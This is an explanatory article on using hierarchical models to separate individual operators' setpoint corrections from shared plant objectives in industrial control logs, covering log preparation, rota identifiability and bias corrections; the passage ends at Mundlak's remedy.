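# Hierarchical models for separating individual operator offsets from shared plant objectives in correction logs

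## What operator corrections are and why they are hard to read

Chemical plants, power stations and waterworks run mostly under automatic control, but an operator at a console can overrule the controller. An operator correction is a recorded override in which the operator enters a setpoint different from the one the controller set or recommended, tightens a limit, or switches the controller to manual. The control system time-stamps each correction and stores it in the plant's correction log. Engineers who want a controller to improve with use are interested in this log because it shows when experienced operators thought the controller was wrong.

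Operator corrections are hard to read because the log records the change but not the reason for it. Some corrections serve the plant's shared objective, meaning the trade-offs and limits that should guide its operation regardless of who is at the console. Others come from one person's caution, a crew's routine or a sticking valve. Hierarchical models are a statistical method for separating the two. Such a model uses the same data to estimate simultaneously what a group of operators has in common and how each operator differs from the group.

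### Setpoints, limits and manual mode

A distributed control system is the network of computers that runs a large industrial site. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a supervisory computer that sends setpoints to local controllers around the plant, each of which reads its sensors and moves its own valves, pumps or heaters. A setpoint is the target value for a measured quantity such as a temperature. If the setpoint is 180 °C and the sensor reads 178 °C, the controller adds heat until the two agree. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change the setpoints.

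A person or a program still has to choose those setpoints. Operators who adjust them by hand through a shift (one turn of duty on one date) are practising what Hydrocarbon Processing's *2020 AFPM Summit* (2020) calls manual multivariable control. Many refineries and chemical plants instead leave this to a model predictive controller, a program that uses a model of the process to forecast how each adjustment will affect many measurements at once, and then picks the best combination of moves. Honeywell's *Method and apparatus for real time model predictive control operator support*, a patent for a tool that advises operators, defines the usual terms. A controlled variable, such as a flow, is a quantity to be kept near a setpoint or inside a range. A manipulated variable, such as a valve position, is one the program adjusts to do this, within a permitted range of its own. The limits are the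 ends of these ranges.

Limits matter because a plant is usually most profitable when it runs right beside one. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Boder compares an optimising controller to cruise control set at 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway. Steady control lets the driver stay close to the limit without crossing it.

In manual mode, the operator takes a variable away from the controller and sets it by hand. Brian Sullivan, in an article on troubleshooting control problems for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020), treats long periods in manual as a leading sign of a bad controller, because operators quickly lose patience with one that works poorly. He also notes that operators switch to manual temporarily to handle a large disturbance, such as when an ethylene plant swaps one furnace for another. The same log entry can therefore reflect an operator's dissatisfaction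 with the controller or a routine step in a planned job.

Most plants already keep the data for a correction log. ABB's *Workflow mining of operator audit trails* reports that the historian, a plant's central database of past operation, usually stores manual interventions, including setpoint changes and valve movements, as an audit trail. It also reports that operators often repeat much the same intervention over weeks, months or years. This repetition makes the log tempting to learn from.

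### Clamped limits

A few dozen corrections that may each look trivial can together stop an optimiser from doing anything. Boder recounts being called to an oil refinery where operators had switched off a large optimisation scheme covering a catalytic cracker and the distillation units behind it. He found that operators had gradually clamped most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, leaving the optimiser almost nothing to adjust. In his experience, this is the most common problem with multivariable controllers.

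Limits that may each seem sensible at the time can combine to remove most of a plant's operating region without anyone intending it. Boder's simplest case is a distillation column with two handles, the temperature at the top and the flow to the reboiler that heats the bottom. If an operator halves the permitted range of each handle, a quarter of the original operating region is left. Doing the same to five handles leaves about 3%.

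Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, measured the effect on a working refinery column whose controller handles 47 variables. They call the limits in the controller's technical documentation "ideal". "Real" limits are those that operators set temporarily to handle a disturbance and should restore afterwards. Their method solves the controller's steady-state optimisation with the limits as the operators left them, then again with one limit restored to its documented value. The difference between the two results is the loss due to that limit.

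Vargan and colleagues found seven limits constraining the optimiser at one hour in a 48-hour record. Four were at their documented values. Operators had set the other three slightly tighter than documented: 368 instead of 369, 316 instead of 326, and 191.5 instead of 195. One of these changes lasted 12 hours before the operator reversed it, and Vargan and colleagues recommend examining the other two more closely.

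That 12-hour change is hard to interpret because it could equally reflect a temporary disturbance or one cautious operator's shift, after which a colleague put the limit back. The calculated loss does not show which explanation is right, because it assumes the documented limits are correct. Boder lists a missing constraint among the main reasons operators turn controllers off. If the operators know of a real danger that the documentation omits, the "loss" is necessary to avoid it.

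Some sites prevent clamping by locking most limits, so operators can only switch the controller on or off and change a few essential values. Boder says few plants do this. Locking limits would make the correction log much less informative, because an operator who dislikes a locked limit could show it only by switching off the whole controller.

### An invented column

As a simple example, an invented plant has one distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and a controller that recommends a temperature setpoint for the lower part of the column. McMillan explains in *How to Improve Setpoints in Industrial Processes* that temperature serves as an indirect measure of composition in distillation columns. In the invented column, a higher setpoint drives more of the light component out of the bottom product, which makes that product purer and uses more steam.

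Twelve operators run the column in four fixed crews of three, and the members of a crew work the same shifts. On each 12-hour shift, one member of the crew on duty sits at the console and either accepts the controller's recommended setpoint or enters another value. The correction is the operator's setpoint minus the recommendation, in °C. If the controller recommends 92.0 °C and the operator enters 94.0 °C, the correction is +2.0 °C.

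### What a correction of +2.0 °C might mean

Quite different situations could produce that same entry in the invented log.

- The operator may be acting on an aim that everyone at the plant shares. Perhaps the recommendation runs too near the purity limit, and any of the twelve would have moved away from it. A learning controller ought to copy this correction.
- It may be a personal margin of comfort. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* describes a "safety cushion" that varies with the operator's knowledge and experience and keeps the process away from its real constraints. McMillan writes of operators' "sweet spots" and "war stories", and says that operators who cannot see live performance figures will naturally choose whatever setpoint promises the least disruption, stress and extra work.
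- It may be crew routine. AIChE's author, Sullivan, advises engineers to interview operators from several crews, because crews can approach the same problem differently.
- The operator may be responding to a passing condition, such as an unusual feed or a cold night. A related habit is to change a setpoint just to hurry the controller along, which Sullivan also describes. An operator who does this may want 93 °C and type 94 °C to get there sooner, so the logged number overstates the temperature actually wanted.
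- Equipment may be at fault. If the sensor reads 2 °C too high, an operator who agrees entirely with the recommendation has to enter +2.0 °C to obtain it. McMillan names measurement error, poor valves and worn equipment among the reasons why operators bias setpoints.
- The operator may be mistaken. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, give the case of a paper dryer with two moisture targets. One steam supply reaches its limit, and the controller deliberately lets the first moisture drift off target so as to bring the second closer. The move is correct, but to someone used to simpler controllers it looks like an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may switch a controller off whenever they do not understand it, possibly for the rest of the shift.
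- Finally, the operator may be curious. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines an operator who ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing, with a spare already to hand, because she wants to find out how reliable the warnings are.

Boder and McMillan write from long experience but give no counts, so their accounts show that these causes occur but not how often. Several causes can also contribute to a single correction, such as when a nervous operator has a bad sensor on a cold night.

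Agreement among operators is only limited evidence that they share a sound aim. Suppose all twelve learned the job from the same trainer, who wrongly believed that the column runs poorly below 93 °C. All twelve would then correct upwards, and the log would look the same as if they shared a sound aim. An error or habit that every operator shares is a common bias, and comparing operators cannot reveal it.

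### Averages and separate models

The obvious first step, averaging all the corrections and adding the result to the controller's recommendation, gives more weight to operators who make more corrections. Suppose that in one month at the invented plant, eleven operators make 10 corrections each, averaging +0.5 °C, and the twelfth makes 90, averaging +3.0 °C (figures chosen for this calculation only). The average over all 200 corrections is about +1.6 °C, which is more than three times what eleven of the operators ask for and about half of what the twelfth does. The twelfth operator made 45% of the corrections and accounts for 83% of the summed temperature change.

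Averaging within each operator first and then across operators lowers the figure to about +0.7 °C, which is better, but it gives an operator with two corrections the same weight as one with two hundred. It also ignores the process state, meaning the feed, load, weather, equipment status and active alarms at the time of each correction. The twelfth operator may just have been on duty for a bad batch of feed. An operator offset is a steady difference from the average operator in the same conditions.

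The opposite approach is to fit a separate model to each operator, which captures individual differences but discards what the operators share. Suppose that one operator's corrections typically scatter by 2 °C around that operator's own average. Ten corrections then determine the average only to within about 0.6 °C either way, so an average of +0.5 °C is indistinguishable from zero. Eleven separate models would each give a similarly inconclusive result. Yet if each average were as likely to fall below zero as above it, the chance of all eleven being positive would be 1 in 2,048. This is strong evidence of something common to the group, but it appears only when the operators are analyzed together. Separate models also provide no information about a thirteenth operator who joins the plant.

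A hierarchical model estimates each operator's value as a weighted average of that operator's own data and the group mean, which is called partial pooling. It gives the group mean more weight when an operator has made few corrections.

How far such a model can be trusted with a real log depends on how many corrections and operators it needs to separate the shared part from the individual part, and on whether a persistent correction must reflect a preference. A correction can recur for a year because of a miscalibrated sensor rather than anything the operator wants. The clamped limits at Boder's refinery stayed in place long enough to defeat the optimiser, although nobody had chosen that outcome.

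No published study appears to have fitted a hierarchical model to setpoint corrections from a working plant, so the evidence on both questions comes from studies of operator performance, from preference learning (training models on people's choices and ratings) and from economics. Each of the closest studies lacks some part of the problem. Pietila and Haavisto (2010), in *Comparison of operator performance in a mineral processing plant*, observe that the differences between operators, and their causes, are rarely known explicitly. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the kinds of data that a plant historian records to predict whether operators would respond correctly to alarms, but they studied a simulated formaldehyde plant and used a logistic regression and a Bayesian network. Haldi (2013) is the closest in method, having fitted mixed models, the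 family that includes most hierarchical regressions, to how office workers open windows and lower blinds, and studied how the occupants differed. But office workers adjust a window largely for their own comfort, so Haldi's data contain no counterpart to a plant's shared objective.

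## Turning control-system logs into a table of corrections

A model of operator corrections needs a table with one row for each occasion when an operator could have made a correction, including those when the operator made none. Each row gives the controller's recommendation, the operator's response, the operator's name and the process state beforehand. Plants do not usually keep such a table, so an analyst has to assemble it from the audit trail, the sensor data and the shift rota. Some of the analyst's choices affect how many corrections the table contains and which operators they are attributed to.

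### What the audit trail records

An ideal audit-trail entry records the time, the tag (the plant's code for an instrument or piece of equipment), the old and new values, the account logged in at the console, and the mode (automatic or manual). Real logs often lack some of these fields. Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues, in *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, list the common fields of an alarm and event log as the time stamp, tag, alarm identifier, event type, plant area, priority, change of state and a text description. Their list includes neither an old value nor an account name. The analyst can usually recover the old value from the last setpoint that the historian stored before the change, but a missing account name is much harder to replace.

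Most of a raw log is irrelevant to corrections. In *Monitoring Safety of Process Operations Using Industrial Workflows*, Dasani, Shah and colleagues studied one boiler start-up at the University of Alberta's heating plant. The control system stored 735 alarms and events in three hours, and the exported spreadsheet had about 225 columns. The researchers kept only seven columns and the 23 events about burner switching.

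One of those seven columns gives the state the operator ordered for a burner, and another gives the burner's actual state. A correction table should use the ordered state, because the actual one also depends on how quickly the equipment responds. Dasani and colleagues found that the entries for burner 1 were tagged as burner 5, which nobody lit that day, so someone who knows the plant needs to check the tags.

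The table also needs the controller's recommendation, which an audit trail of operator actions may not include. The simulator log in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) is a good model because it has separate columns for the setting an AI agent suggested, the setting the human chose, and the difference between them. If a plant has not stored its controller's recommendations, engineers can sometimes reconstruct them by rerunning the controller on old data, but only if they still have the version and settings used at the time.

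### Joining the sensor data and the rota

*Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes an experimental plant with three records. The control system stores a reading from every sensor once a second and writes changes in actuator settings to a time-stamped log, while an electronic lab journal holds the details of each run and any changes to the equipment. In a working plant, the historian, audit trail and maintenance records serve the same purposes, and the rota lists the crew on duty.

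Time stamps link these records, so the clocks have to agree. NIST warns that a device with an inaccurate clock logs inaccurate time stamps, and recommends a common time across all devices. If the console's clock runs five minutes fast, a change made at 10:00 is stamped 10:05, and the five minutes after the correction look like the five minutes before it. Hu and colleagues also mention missing records and inconsistent time formats. Converting every time stamp to UTC first avoids ambiguity when the clocks go back and one hour of the night shift occurs twice.

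### Grouping entries into episodes

Operators often make one change in several steps. If each step became a row, a single decision would count as several corrections.

ABB's researchers faced this problem with six months of data from a medium-sized power plant. Its historian stores 8,000 signals and receives about 80 million events of all kinds a year, many of them alarms. ABB's tool builds a case by starting from one manual intervention and adding events close to it in time until it reaches a long enough gap. It then calculates moving averages of the signals involved just before the case, and treats any signal that differs from its long-term average by more than a threshold as a candidate cause.

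This comparison is a sensible start, but ABB applied it only to signals that were part of the case. An operator who raised a column's temperature because of poor feed upstream could therefore seem to have acted for no reason.

ABB's tool has a slider for the length of the gap, and its researchers had not settled on a best value. The choice greatly affects how many episodes a log yields. In *Towards Operator 4.0, Increasing Production Efficiency and Reducing Operator Workload*, Dörgő, Varga and colleagues (2018) analysed about four months of logs from a coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil, at the Danube Refinery in Hungary. Grouping actions within 10 seconds of each other gave almost 10,000 series, while splitting the log only at gaps of more than 240 seconds gave a little over 5,000 longer episodes. They chose 10 seconds because an earlier study had put operators' reaction time at about 20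 seconds, so actions closer together than that probably had the same trigger. They based the 240 seconds on process engineers' knowledge of the unit.

If only 5,000 of those 10,000 series were independent decisions, treating them all as independent would make the standard errors about 30% too small.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the invented plant. Suppose an operator enters a new setpoint at 10:00:00, 10:00:08, 10:03, 10:40 and 13:00. Allowing a maximum gap of 10 seconds between entries in an episode gives four episodes, 240 seconds gives three, and 40 minutes gives two. If the column takes about 40 minutes to respond to a change, the operator probably wasn't reacting to the results of earlier entries when making the first four, so two is the most reasonable count.

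Methods such as ABB's and Dörgő's need a limit on how long an episode can grow. Van der Hoorn (2023), in *Identifying procedural automation opportunities in the process industry using pattern mining*, used more than three years of logs from a Shell site in Rotterdam. Operators there act so often that windows extended by each new event became too long, and fixed-length windows solved this. *IoT Miner* (2025), which builds event logs from sensor data, lets the user set a maximum duration and choose to split the data by time gaps, days or changes in a sensor. Since no single gap suits every process, the analyst should repeat the analysis with a shorter gap and a longer one.

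Each episode becomes one row, and its last entry counts as the operator's setpoint. Van der Hoorn describes an operator who responded to a vibration alarm by switching a fan to manual and lowering its speed four times within a minute. Van der Hoorn's method deletes the repeats and keeps only the direction of the change. That is enough for finding common responses, but a correction table also needs the total size of the change.

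A switch to manual has no size in °C, so the table records only when it started and ended. The fan stayed in manual for about nine hours. The analyst should leave such periods out of the list of occasions, because the controller sets nothing then that the operator could correct.

### Occasions without a correction

A list of corrections omits the times an operator left the controller alone. Ten corrections in a month could be most of the 12 recommendations an operator saw, or only 5% of 200.

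In the invented plant, each new recommendation counts as an occasion. If a controller updates continuously, the analyst can instead use fixed times, such as the start of each hour, and leave out hours when the plant was down or the controller was off.

Existing methods for mining logs tend to discard these occasions. Van der Hoorn removes every case in which an alarm cleared after the operator only acknowledged it. In one such stretch, the fan's vibration alarm sounded four times in 20 minutes, and each time the operator acknowledged it within about a minute and did nothing else. These cases are noise in a search for response patterns, but in a correction table they are evidence that an operator was present and chose not to act.

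Periods with no logged actions are often harder to interpret than the actions themselves. Hu and colleagues point out that control systems generally do not record operators talking to colleagues, checking manuals or thinking. An operator who considered a change for ten minutes and decided against it can therefore leave the same record as one who was dealing with a problem elsewhere.

Other console activity can help distinguish agreement from inattention when an operator leaves a recommendation unchanged. Dasani and colleagues report that event databases also store actions such as opening a process trend. If the operator opened the column's screen soon after the recommendation appeared and changed nothing, agreement is more likely, although the operator may have disagreed too slightly to bother correcting it. If there was no activity, the table should mark the occasion as unattended. The analyst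 can then fit the model with and without the unattended rows and compare the results.

### The two-part model

With both kinds of occasion in the table, the analyst can use a hurdle model, which treats the decision to correct and the size of the correction separately. The first part is a logistic equation for the probability *p* that the operator makes a correction:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · *x* + *u*

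Here *x* is the process state, *b* is its effect, *a* sets the average operator's readiness to correct when *x* is zero, and *u* is the amount by which this operator's readiness differs from the average. The second part is a linear equation, which applies only when the operator makes a correction:

correction = *c* + *d* · *x* + *v* + *e*

The terms *c* and *d* play the same roles as *a* and *b*, *v* is the operator offset in °C, and *e* is the scatter from one correction to the next.

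For example, let *x* be 1 when an alarm is active and 0 otherwise, and set *a* = −2 and *b* = 1.5 for illustration. An average operator (*u* = 0) then corrects 12% of recommendations when no alarm is active and 38% when one is. An operator with *u* = 1 corrects 27% and 62%, respectively.

If both operators enter +2.0 °C whenever they correct a recommendation, a model fitted only to correction sizes would show no difference between them. But with no alarm active, the first moves the setpoint by an average of 0.24 °C per recommendation and the second by 0.54 °C, because the second corrects more often.

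The linear equation describes the corrections that operators made, which are not a representative sample of their disagreements with the controller. An operator who would prefer 92.3 °C to a recommended 92.0 °C may not bother to enter the correction. The logged corrections will then be larger than the typical disagreement, so a controller should not apply their average size to every recommendation.

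### What the account name proves

An account name shows which login was active at the console, and the person typing may be someone else. NIST's guide, which is voluntary, accepts several arrangements that make this likely:

- Shared credentials are common, and some operating systems used in plants allow only one group password for each level of access.
- Many systems run continuously with operators logged on at all times. NIST mentions a "log-over" capability for these systems, presumably so that one operator can take over from another without interrupting the session.
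- In an emergency, typing a password could delay the operator's response, and NIST says that identification requirements should not hamper local emergency actions.
- For people working on site, a plant may use physical access controls and logs in place of individual logins. For remote access, NIST expects the system to identify and log each person before allowing the use of a shared account.

It may be easier to prove who made a correction when it came from a remote engineer than when it came from the control room. Door records help by showing who was in the room, but they don't identify the person at the keyboard.

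The analyst needs fixed rules for assigning names, preferably before looking at the corrections:

- **Personal login.** Use the name if the login changed when that person took over the console.
- **Shared login.** Use the person whom the rota puts at the console, provided that attendance records confirm it, and mark the name as coming from the rota.
- **Unsigned hours.** If only the crew is certain, enter the crew and leave the operator blank. The row still contributes to the estimates for the crew and the plant. Creating an extra operator called "unknown" would blend several people's habits into one.
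- **Handovers.** Within 15 minutes of a shift change, leave the operator blank unless a new personal login comes before the correction. A setpoint that the next operator merely inherits does not count as that operator's correction.
- **Two people at one console.** Enter the correction once, leave the operator blank and note both names. A trainee may have typed a value that the trainer chose.

Guessing at names to fill the gaps is risky because wrong names can hide real differences between operators.

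### Measuring the process state before the correction

A correction changes the process, so the analyst has to use process measurements taken before it. When an operator of the invented column raises the setpoint by 2 °C, steam use goes up. If the analyst averages steam flow over the whole hour, high steam flow will appear to prompt upward corrections when it is partly their result. Including that average in the model would also hide some of the operator offset, because operators who correct upwards more often would have higher steam flows.

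Researchers using a simulator can avoid this difficulty. Amazu and colleagues triggered each fault 60 seconds into a session, so they knew when to start timing the operator's response. A plant log rarely has a clear starting point, but the time of the recommendation can serve as one. The analyst can then measure the state over the 30 minutes before each recommendation, which treats corrected and uncorrected occasions alike. If an important alarm sounds between the recommendation and the correction, the analyst can start a new occasion at the alarm.

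Laboratory results should be entered in the table with the time they reached the control room, since an operator cannot respond to a result before seeing it. Earlier corrections also affect the present state, so the full table should include the setpoint in force before each correction.

The five rows below come from the invented plant, where shifts change at 06:00 and 18:00. Feed and alarms cover the 30 minutes before the recommendation, and "screen opened" shows whether anyone opened the column's screen soon afterward.

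| Recommendation time | Crew | Operator and evidence | Feed (t/h) | Alarms | Screen opened | Recommended (°C) | Entered (°C) | Correction (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 08:00 | A | 2, personal login | 40 | 0 | Yes | 92.0 | 94.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 March, 13:00 | A | 2, personal login | 41 | 0 | Yes | 92.0 | – | None |
| 3 March, 18:05 | Blank | Blank, handover | 44 | 1 | Yes | 92.5 | 93.5 | +1.0 |
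| 4 March, 02:00 | B | 5, rota and attendance record | 46 | 0 | No | 92.5 | – | None |
| 4 March, 10:00 | A | Blank, two people at console | 45 | 1 | Yes | 92.5 | 94.0 | +1.5 |

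## Checking whether the shift rota lets operator effects be separated

Even thousands of rows of corrections may not show whether a habit belongs to one operator or to a whole crew. Whether they do depends on who worked with whom, and in what conditions. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it, so if the rota makes an effect unidentifiable, another year of the same rota won't help. An analyst can find most such problems by checking the rota and the process records before fitting any model.

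### Nested and crossed rotas

A rota is nested when each operator works with only one crew, and crossed when operators work with several. The invented plant has fixed crews, so its rota is nested. The table shows how many console shifts four of its operators worked in a year, with a crossed rota for comparison.

| Operator | Nested: with crew A | Nested: with crew B | Crossed: with crew A | Crossed: with crew B |
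|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

To allow for crew routines, the equation for the size of a correction needs one more term:

correction = *c* + *d* · *x* + *r* + *v* + *e*

Here *r* is the routine of the crew on duty, in °C. As before, *x* is the process state, *v* is the operator offset and *e* is the scatter.

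Suppose that corrections at the invented plant average +0.5 °C under given conditions, while crew A's three operators average +1.0, +2.0 and +1.5 °C (figures chosen for illustration). The nested rota is good enough to show that operator 2 enters 1.0 °C more than operator 1, because both work in the same crew. But the crew as a whole is 1.0 °C above the plant average, and this has two possible explanations. Crew A may have a routine that adds 1.0 °C, with offsets of −0.5, +0.5 and 0 °C among its members. Or it may have no routine, and its members may happen to have offsets of +0.5, +1.5 and +1.0 °C. Both explanations fit every row of the log equally well. They differ only in what operator 2 would enter in a crew with no routine of its own, which is +1.0 °C under the first explanation and +2.0 °C under the second.

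If operators never change crews, the analyst can estimate the sum *r* + *v* for each operator. Estimating one value per crew instead can hide differences between operators. Bushnell and Wolfram (2009), in *The Guy at the Controls*, matched hourly fuel records from five American power plants to their rotas. At the two plants where anonymous codes identified individual operators, the best operator used about 3% and 1.9% less fuel per unit of electricity than the worst. At the other three, where they knew only which of four crews was on duty, they found no detectable differences. One of those three plants also had software that showed operators the best settings, so the crew labels may not be the only reason no differences were found. But each label covered almost 2,200 hours a year, more than one person works, so each crew's estimate must have averaged several people together.

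### Connected sets

Labour economists face the same problem with wages. In 1999 Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced a model that adds a worker effect to a firm effect, much as the equation above adds *v* to *r*. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain that if no workers join or leave a firm, we can't tell whether it pays well or employs people who would earn well anywhere. Workers who change firms let us separate the two effects, because the worker effect stays the same while the firm effect changes.

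If some people have worked at both firms 1 and 3, and others at both firms 2 and 3, the analyst can compare firms 1 and 2 through firm 3, even if no one has worked at both 1 and 2. Firms linked by shared workers, directly or through other firms, form a connected set together with their workers.

Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002), in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, give a simple way to find these sets. For a plant, it works as follows:

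1. Draw a dot for every operator and every crew, with a line wherever an operator has worked with a crew.
2. Start with one crew and add everyone who has worked with it.
3. Add every crew that those people have worked with, then everyone who has worked with those crews, and so on until there is nobody left to add. This is one connected set.
4. If any crews remain, start again with one of them.

With *N* operators, *J* crews and *G* connected sets, *N* + *J* − *G* effects are estimable, including the mean of each set. The invented plant has 12 operators and 4 crews.

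| Rota at the invented plant | Connected sets | Estimable effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes crew | 4 | 12 |
| Operator 3 (crew A) sometimes covers for crew B | 3 | 13 |
| Operator 6 (crew B) also covers for crew C, and operator 9 (crew C) for crew D | 1 | 15 |

The 12 effects in the first row are the operators' averages. The 15 effects in the last row are one overall mean, 11 differences between operators and 3 differences between crews.

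At a plant with several consoles, the analyst should draw a second graph with consoles in place of crews. If an operator works at only one console and nobody else uses it, the model cannot separate that operator's habits from the quirks of the equipment the console controls.

How the analyst codes the names also affects the graph. When a rota listed two people as the operator, Bushnell and Wolfram gave the pair its own code, which produced 16 operator effects from 12 people at one plant. This is reasonable for measuring fuel use, but a pair with its own code does not link crews through either member.

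These links are useful only if the model's assumptions hold. The model assumes that operator 3 follows crew B's routine rather than crew A's when covering for crew B. Bonhomme and colleagues note that the wage model similarly rules out any effect of a worker's previous firm. If operator 3 keeps following crew A's routine, the model will find no difference between the crews and will attribute the routine to the personal habits of crew A's members. The model also assumes that moves are unrelated to temporary shocks. If operator 3 covers for crew B only when the column is in trouble, and the table does not record the trouble, the model will attribute the effect of the trouble to crew B's routine.

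### Too few operators who change crews

A connected rota can still give poor estimates. Suppose operators 3, 6 and 9 each make 40 corrections with their own crew and 10 with the crew they cover for, and corrections scatter by 2 °C as before. The difference between crews A and B then has a standard error of √(4/40 + 4/10), or about 0.7 °C. Crews A and D are three links apart, so the standard error of their difference is about 1.2 °C. More corrections by the other nine operators would barely help, because each has an unknown offset.

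These errors also make the crews look more different than they are. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but calculating the variance squares the errors, so they add up instead of cancelling. Even if all four crews had identical routines, their estimates in this example would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 °C.

Andrews, Gill and colleagues (2008), in *High wage workers and low wage firms*, call this problem limited-mobility bias and show that it grows as the number of movers falls. It also distorts the estimated relationship between crew and operator effects. The data determine the sum of a crew's routine and its members' offsets quite precisely, so if the estimate for the routine is too high, the estimates for the members are too low. A plant could therefore seem to have put its most cautious operators in its least cautious crews when it had not.

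The bias can be large even in national datasets. Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, studied Swedish firms with at least 15 movers each, and 45 on average. They estimated that firm effects explained 6% of the variance in earnings. When they randomly discarded movers until about four per firm remained, the estimate for the same firms rose to 13%. Methods that estimate and subtract the noise gave nearly the same answer however many movers remained.

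The usual standard errors may be too small when only a few operators link the crews. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, show that precision depends on how easily the graph could be split in two by removing a few links. In a weakly connected network of North Carolina teachers, conventional standard errors were about 40% too small on average. The invented plant's crews are also weakly connected, because losing any one of the three covering operators would split the chain. If an operator from crew D also covered for crew A, the chain would become a ring, and the crews would stay connected after the loss of any one covering operator.

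Mixed-effects models reduce limited-mobility bias by pulling noisy estimates towards the mean, and Abowd and McKinney recommend wider use of them for this reason in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023). But they point out that these models produce an estimate for every person and firm even when the graph is disconnected. An analyst could fit one to the invented plant's nested rota and get twelve operator offsets and four crew routines, with no sign that anything was wrong.

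In that case the model's assumptions determine how it divides a crew's average between routine and members. Suppose it estimates a standard deviation of 0.6 °C for operator offsets and 0.3 °C for crew routines. The average of three offsets has a variance of 0.36/3 = 0.12, and the routine has a variance of 0.09. Given plenty of corrections, the model will assign 0.09/0.21, or 43%, of any crew's difference from the plant average to its routine. It will split Crew A's 1.0 °C difference into 0.43 °C of routine and 0.57 °C of personal offset, even if the routine caused all of it. The 43% comes from comparing only four crews and assumes that like-minded operators did not end up in the same crew.

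### Crews that always face the same conditions

Changing the members of a crew does not help if the crew always works in the same conditions. Suppose crews A and C always worked days, crews B and D always worked nights, and corrections were 0.5 °C higher at night. The cause could be the cold or the habits of the night crews. If only crew B worked permanent nights and the others rotated, the other three crews' corrections could reveal the effect of night work, provided that it affects every crew alike.

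Cox (2023), in *Data-Driven Control Insights*, describes three cases from a unit with 21 controllers and three crews on eight-hour shifts. Cox wrote the article for Seeq, which sells the software it demonstrates. The software calculated how much time each controller spent in manual mode under each crew, and the plant then investigated the unusual results.

| Controller | Use of manual mode | Reading from crew averages alone | What the plant found or did |
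|---|---|---|---|
| TC109 | Crew 3 used automatic less than half the time, unlike the others | Crew 3 avoids the controller | Gave Crew 3 more training on this new controller |
| FC157 and TC119 | All three crews left both in manual | The whole plant prefers manual | Found that the control valves were the wrong size |
| PC117 | Crew 3 used manual 15–50% of the time | Crew 3 has a habit of using manual | Found that the loop oscillates after a procedure scheduled only on Crew 3's shift |

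A model with only a plant average and a crew effect would give misleading results for the last two cases, FC157 and TC119. It would estimate a high average use of manual and almost no difference between crews, which is also what a shared preference for manual would produce. Comparing crews cannot reveal a cause they all share, whether it is a bad valve or a common bias. A controller that learned from these estimates would leave both loops in manual and do nothing about the valves.

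For PC117, the same model would estimate a large effect for Crew 3, and managers might respond by retraining a crew that was dealing sensibly with an oscillating loop. Adding the time since the last procedure to the model would help if Crew 3 also worked plenty of hours unaffected by the procedure. If the crew used manual control only after the procedure, a general dislike of the controller would be unlikely to explain it. We still could not tell from the log whether Crews 1 and 2 would have done the same, because they never faced the oscillation. If every hour of Crew 3's shifts came after the procedure, the model could not separate the crew's effect from the procedure's.

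TC109 and PC117 look much alike in the mode data. According to Cox, conversations with Crew 3 revealed the procedure behind PC117. Cox doesn't say why Crew 3 avoided TC109 or whether the training worked, so the crew may have had a good reason for avoiding it too.

### When senior operators get the difficult periods

Plants often match operators to conditions for good reason, for example by asking senior operators to cover start-ups or bad batches of feed. This conflicts with the standard mixed-effects model's assumption that operator offsets are independent of the process state. *Fixed or Random Effects* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) says that real data rarely satisfy this assumption and that analysts often ignore it.

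Suppose a senior and a junior operator at the invented plant each make 100 corrections. Difficult periods account for 80 of the senior operator's corrections and 20 of the junior's. Both enter 1.0 °C more in difficult periods than in easy ones, but in the same conditions the senior operator always enters 1.0 °C less than the junior. If the analyst pools the corrections, those from difficult periods average only 0.4 °C higher than those from easy periods, because they come mostly from the operator who enters less. A standard mixed-effects model estimates the difference at between 0.4 °C and the correct 1.0 °C.

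He and colleagues derive a formula for this error when there are many groups. In the notation used here, the bias in *d* is approximately

*ρ* · *s*ᵥ · *s*ₘ / {*s*ₓ² · [1 + *s*ₘ²/*s*ₓ² + (*n* − 1) · *s*ᵥ²/*s*ₑ²]}

where *s*ᵥ is the standard deviation of operator offsets, *s*ₘ that of operators' average conditions, *s*ₓ that of conditions around each operator's own average, and *s*ₑ that of the scatter. The correlation between offsets and average conditions is *ρ*, and each operator makes *n* corrections. With *s*ᵥ = 0.6, *s*ₘ = 0.5, *s*ₓ = 1, *s*ₑ = 2 and *ρ* = 0.7, the bias is about 0.10 °C per unit of *x* when *n* is 10, and 0.02 °C when *n* is 100. For only twelve operators this is a rough guide.

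The formula helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether the bias matters. He and colleagues note that Clark and Linzer, whose simulations analysts often cite to justify standard mixed-effects models, made group effects as large as the scatter within groups. With group effects that large, the bias shrinks quickly as *n* grows. When corrections scatter much more than operators differ, as in the invented plant, it takes many more rows to make the bias negligible.

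The economist Yair Mundlak published a remedy in 1978, which is to add each operator's average conditions, *m*, to the model:

correction = *c* + *d* · *x* + *g* · *m* + *v* + *e*

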